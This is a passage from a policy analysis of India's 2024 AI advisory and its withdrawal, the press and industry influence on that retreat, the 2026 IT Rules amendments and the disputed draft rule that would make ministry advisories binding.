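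Disagreement inside the government may also have made the advisory easier to abandon. One official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that it resulted from the influence of another agency, which they do not name, and was not the ministry's own idea. They describe the ministry as favouring a "light touch approach" while some others in government wanted more regulation, and one official involved in AI policy thought the ministry was "not doing enough". The government had told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI. If the ministry had never wanted a permission system, it would have had little reason to defend one against the industry.

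The official's account deserves some caution because it is a single anonymous remark, made after the advisory had become an embarrassment. Sinha recalls that in 2015, when the government withdrew a draft encryption policy within a month, it blamed the poor drafting on a junior officer. The March letter carries the name of the ministry's own coordinator for cyber law, though that only shows who sent it. Chandrasekhar's anger at Gemini also gave the ministry its own motive, and he spent several days defending the permission requirement. A request from another agency would help explain why the ministry backed down so quickly, but the protests would still be the most likely reason for the timing.

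Nachiappan (2024), in *India’s Nimble AI Approach*, sees the withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. That reading is generous, because the ministry could have found most of the problems by consulting companies before it sent the letter.

### MediaNama's share

MediaNama's briefing is unlikely to have started the retreat, because Chandrasekhar had exempted start-ups eight days earlier and Vaishnaw had already described the advisory as advice to test models. The briefing came only three days before the written revision and was held as a call for paying subscribers. MediaNama's two earlier articles could have had more effect because they came out while the ministry was still deciding what to do.

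The content of the revision suggests that industry's objections had more influence. Start-ups had complained about having to wait for permission, and the ministry removed that requirement. The Fifth Elephant's contributors had asked who needed to file a status report, and the ministry removed that requirement too. MediaNama's seven questions did not mention the report or the burden on small companies, although its question about excluding start-ups came close to the issue of burden. If the ministry had been responding mainly to doubts about its legal authority, it would probably have cited a provision for the clauses it kept, or moved them into a draft rule. It did neither in March. It also made the metadata request harder after MediaNama had questioned whether it was feasible.

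This comparison cannot completely separate the two influences. The permission clause placed the heaviest burden on companies and had the weakest legal basis, so the ministry would have dropped it first whichever objection it found more persuasive. The Fifth Elephant's list also contained legal objections, and start-ups may have taken some of them from press coverage, where they had several sources to choose from.

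Independent accounts give little support for crediting MediaNama with the revision. PSA credits public debate, AZB & Partners credit industry, and datenschutz notizen emphasises start-ups. "Public debate" certainly includes the specialist press, but also newspapers, law firms and everyone who complained on X. Chandrasekhar complained about "noise and confusion" but did not identify any of the critics he had in mind.

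There is a better argument that the press as a whole helped bring about the revision. The ministry had sent the first advisory to eight companies, and the Fifth Elephant's contributors complained about the lack of publicly available sources for it. News reports told people outside those companies about the permission requirement and gave them the advisory's wording, including the phrases "under-testing / unreliable" and "explicit permission", which critics then challenged. Without that coverage, the recipients might have negotiated with the ministry in private, and small companies might have learned of the requirement only when an official asked why they had not complied.

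MediaNama can claim a part in the revision, but probably not a decisive one. NDTV published nearly the whole advisory from a syndicated feed, so the wording was available to many newsrooms at once and would have reached founders without MediaNama. A specialist outlet could add sustained attention to the legal questions after the ministers had tried to calm the start-ups. MediaNama was still asking about the advisory's legal basis on 12 March, after a minister had assured most start-ups that they were exempt.

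## The dispute over binding advisories, 2025 to 2026

In February 2026 the ministry moved part of its revised advisory into the IT Rules, using the procedure it had skipped in 2024. It published a draft amendment on 22 October 2025, notified the final text on 10 February and brought it into force ten days later.

### What became law in February 2026

The amendment turned two of the revised advisory's requests into binding duties. Intermediaries must label lawful AI-generated content and attach traceable metadata to it. According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, they must also use technical measures against unlawful AI content, including deepfakes, or lose their Section 79 protection. The law firm Freshfields says the largest social media companies and other intermediaries should prepare procedures for users to declare synthetic content. The amendment regulates synthetic content, not the reliability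 of models, so the warning label for unreliable models, the consent popup and the clause on bias remained non-binding requests.

Consultation improved the definition of "synthetic", a term PSA had complained in 2024 needed defining. After receiving comments on the October draft, the ministry narrowed the definition to exclude routine and good-faith uses, as an analysis on Mondaq explains.

The amendment also cut the time for removing content after a government notice from 36 hours to three. The public had no chance to comment on this change because the October draft had not mentioned it. In March MediaNama (2026) filed a request under India's Right to Information Act, asking whether the ministry had consulted the public, other ministries or industry about the three-hour limit, and whether the law ministry had advised on its legality. Industry associations had criticised the limit too, but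 S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, told companies at a closed meeting on 25 February that there would be no extensions or exemptions.

In an April 2026 podcast interview with The Wire, Pahwa cited reporting by the journalist Aditi Agrawal that Krishnan had told platforms ten days was enough because they should have started preparing when the draft amendment came out. That is a fair reply about labels and metadata, but the three-hour limit was not in the draft, so companies could not have prepared for it. Pahwa added that none of the platforms had implemented the new requirements when he and his colleagues checked.

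### Draft Rule 3(4)

On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed to make its advisories binding. It had kept issuing them since 2024. The Hindu reported that in an advisory dated 29 December 2025, the ministry told large platforms to detect and remove obscene content automatically. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that no rule explicitly tied safe harbour to compliance with advisories, so platforms could contest them or delay complying.

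Draft Rule 3(4), set out in MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), would close that gap by requiring intermediaries to follow any advisory, clarification, order, direction, guideline, code of practice or standard operating procedure from the ministry. Each of these would have to concern the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of the part of the IT Rules that contains the due diligence duties. Compliance would become part of due diligence, so an intermediary that ignored an advisory would risk losing its safe harbour.

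The draft sets four conditions for a binding document. The first advisory of March 2024 would have met only one of them clearly:

| Condition in draft Rule 3(4) | The first advisory |
|---|---|
| Issued in writing | Met |
| Specifies its statutory provision or legal basis | Cited Rule 3, but no provision that authorised a permission requirement |
| Specifies its scope and the intermediaries it applies to | Addressed "intermediaries/platforms"; ministers announced the exemptions separately |
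| Consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules | Doubtful at best for the permission clause |

These conditions answer much of the 2024 criticism on paper, but they are difficult to enforce. ThePrint points out that the draft does not require judicial oversight before a direction takes effect. JSA (2026) expects that a company could challenge an overreaching direction under Article 226 of the Constitution, which allows High Courts to review government action. But the company would have to sue the ministry that regulates it, and either comply in the meantime or risk its safe harbour. A court would have been unlikely to rule on the first advisory in the two weeks it lasted.

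The draft also lacks some protections of the rule-making procedure. The ministry would not have to consult anyone about an advisory, give companies time to prepare or publish the text. It could again write to eight companies and leave everyone else to learn of a binding duty from the press. SFLC.in, a lawyers' digital rights group, objected that the draft includes no transparency requirement and no democratic process for issuing these documents.

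The ministry called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty and make its directions easier to enforce. The claim about legal certainty has some support, because in March 2024 the two ministers had sent conflicting signals about whether companies could ignore the advisory. Under Rule 3(4), a company would at least know that a properly issued advisory was binding, whom it covered and which provision the ministry relied on.

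Companies would be less certain of their future duties, because the ministry could add to them by letter at any time. JSA advised companies to set up a formal process for receiving, reviewing and implementing the ministry's communications. The draft also does not require the ministry to define its terms, so a binding advisory could still leave a word like "unreliable" undefined. The rule would add a new condition to safe harbour, so "clarificatory" is a poor description of it.

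### Pahwa's objections

Pahwa's main objection was that binding advisories looked like a way to bypass Parliament. He told The Wire that rules "have to be tabled before Parliament and approved". He overstated the safeguard, because a rule takes effect without approval and both Houses must agree to annul it. In the same interview, he said he had heard no criticism of the IT Rules from the parliamentary committee responsible for examining them. Parliament would also receive Rule 3(4) itself, so it could object once to the power, but not to each use of it.

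The argument still holds once corrected. Under the IT Act, the government sets guidelines for intermediaries through rules that it lays before Parliament. With Rule 3(4), the ministry would use one rule to exempt all its later guidelines from that procedure. An analysis on Mondaq, which mentions the March 2024 AI advisory as an example, similarly argues that advisories would gain the force of law without the scrutiny that makes delegated legislation legitimate.

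He also objected to the time allowed for comments. The ministry gave the public 15 days, until 14 April, but according to Pahwa, the government's own policy on consultation before legislation sets a minimum of 30. *Feedback on the Draft Information Technology* (2026), a submission from Jawaharlal Nehru University, also called the original period inadequate. The ministry then extended the deadline, first to 29 April (Human Rights Watch, 2026) and later to 7 May. The total of 38 days largely met the complaint about the original text. However, the ministry made further changes to the draft on 21 April, which left only 16 days to comment on them.

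The ministry still insisted on secrecy, and its notice said that it would hold submissions "in fiduciary capacity" and never disclose them, so that people could comment freely. It set the same condition for a meeting with Krishnan that Pahwa attended in April. Pahwa wrote back refusing confidentiality, sent the ministry 70 questions and published them himself. He asked that the questions and his comments be available under the Right to Information Act, and noted that the same ministry had published 600 pages of comments from a 2019 consultation.

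The ministry's promise of confidentiality only prevents the public from seeing who asked for what and whether the final rule reflects it. Companies may have good reason to want confidentiality, since Pahwa said that officials regularly summon platforms to meetings and "harangue" them until they stop resisting. But the promise would not protect a platform from the ministry, which reads every submission. The ministry could have served its stated purpose just as well by letting those who wanted confidentiality request it.

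MediaNama has responded by asking people and organisations for copies of their submissions and publishing them in its own archive. *List of submissions on MeitY’s March 2026 draft IT Rules amendments* (Azdhan, 2026) reproduces the introduction to MediaNama's list for this consultation, which describes the documents as those "that we could get our hands on". A voluntary archive will miss the companies most anxious to keep their lobbying private, but it gives outsiders something to compare with the final text. In 2024 there was no such record of what companies told the ministry in private, which is one reason their part in the retreat is hard to measure.

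Pahwa placed Rule 3(4) in a longer history in a Times of India article written with Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation. He told The Wire that they had argued that successive amendments had created an "infrastructure for censorship". His example was Sahyog, a government portal that sends takedown notices to 72 companies. X had told a court that it received 29,000 such orders in six months, or about 160 a day. Pahwa argued that a platform with three hours to act on each order has no time to consider whether it is lawful and simply complies. Gupta took up the same theme on his own in *Three Justifications—and the AI Accelerant—of India’s Digital Censorship Infrastructure* (2026).

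The article's main insight is that the measures reinforce each other. A binding advisory is harder to resist when a platform also faces a three-hour deadline and depends on the ministry's goodwill. The word "infrastructure" is less useful for judging any single measure, since it groups deepfake labels with secret orders against critics. Pahwa did draw such distinctions elsewhere in the interview. He agreed that platforms should quickly remove intimate images shared without consent, and wanted more transparency and accountability where a post's illegality is disputable.

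### What the courts might do

Pahwa pointed to the Bombay High Court's ruling on the government's fact-check unit as a rare case in which a court had stopped the ministry. The April 2023 amendment that added the words "by itself" to Rule 3(1)(b) also provided for the unit. It required intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to keep their services free of content about the central government's business that the unit identified as fake, false or misleading. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged the provision. Two judges disagreed with each other in January 2024, and in September a third judge decided against the government. He held that the provision exceeded the IT Act and violated constitutional rights, including free speech, and that the phrase "fake, false or misleading" was too vague.

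The grounds closely match the two main objections to the first advisory, even though the ministry had followed the rule-making procedure in this case. A duty set out in a rule is therefore still invalid if the Act gives no power to impose it. Both Rule 3(4) itself and any advisory that goes beyond the Act could be challenged. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026), which asked the ministry to withdraw the draft immediately, cites the Kamra case.

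But the ruling does not guarantee that a challenge would succeed. Pahwa acknowledged that courts had upheld the Sahyog system against X's challenge. He also complained that the ministry makes rules faster than courts can strike them down, with two new rules appearing by the time the Bombay court decided. That example is wrong for the IT Rules, because the ministry's notice lists no amendment to them between April 2023 and October 2025. His general point is more convincing for advisories, because the ministry replaced its AI advisory in two weeks, while the Bombay case took about 17 months from the amendment to the third judge's decision.

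Court decisions can also lead to better advisories. In October 2026 a High Court held that telling users about takedown orders against their content is essential to natural justice, although the rules do not require it, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that less than two months later the ministry issued an advisory asking platforms to share takedown notices with affected users. The advisory did not cover secret blocking orders under Section 69A of the IT Act. It partly meets a complaint Pahwa had made in April, that users often never learn who ordered the removal of a post or why. It is also the best example in the ministry's case for binding advisories, since platforms might ignore it if it is not binding. An amendment to the IT Rules would make this requirement binding without doing the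 same for every future advisory.

### The fate of the draft

An official told ThePrint in May that the consultation drew between 4,000 and 7,000 e-mails. The official said the ministry had reviewed them all and should be able to notify the final rules by the end of the month, but it missed that date. According to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), an official said on 22 August that the ministry might notify the rule on advisories separately. The original package also extended government oversight to news posted by ordinary users.

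The draft Rule 3(4) appears to have been neither adopted nor withdrawn by early December. Pahwa had called the consultation a "farce" with a predetermined outcome. The missed deadline suggests the outcome was less settled than he thought, though the August plan shows the ministry still wanted the power he objected to. Meanwhile, the ministry kept using ordinary advisories. In October it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content during protests and asked for labels and added context, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reports.

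### Towards an AI law

Even a binding advisory might not reach the companies the ministry had in mind in March 2024. Rule 3(4) would apply to intermediaries, and the government told Parliament on 29 July 2026 that whether an AI service, including a chatbot, is one "depends upon the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs. The answer is consistent with the Act, but it leaves a chatbot's developer unsure whether the IT Rules apply. It also leaves open Pahwa's question from 2024 about who is responsible for what a chatbot writes. If the ministry wants to require testing or permission for every developer, it needs a law that covers developers whether or not they are intermediaries.

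The government began moving towards a law on AI in the autumn. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. In a speech reported in Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he said that the paper would focus on safety, and that legislation alone could not govern AI. He wanted a "techno-legal solution" and expected industry to take the main responsibility for the risks. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) also lists harm to users among the paper's subjects. On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that only months earlier the government had said it did not need a law covering AI across all sectors at that stage.

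A statute could resolve the objection about legal basis, because Parliament can create a licensing power that the IT Act does not contain. The objection about vagueness would remain, because a law requiring permission for "unreliable" models would be as unclear as the first advisory, while carrying real penalties.

The ministry had meanwhile begun discussing whether to keep safe harbour, according to an Indian Express report that SFLC.in (2026) responded to in November. The talks also covered closer oversight of social media and some form of advance notice to the government about products. Advance notice is less than the permission the ministry demanded in March 2024, but it would again involve officials before a launch. Removing safe harbour would also weaken Rule 3(4), because an advisory would be binding only through the threat of losing that protection.

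Vaishnaw's consultation paper was due by early November. It was still delayed on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).
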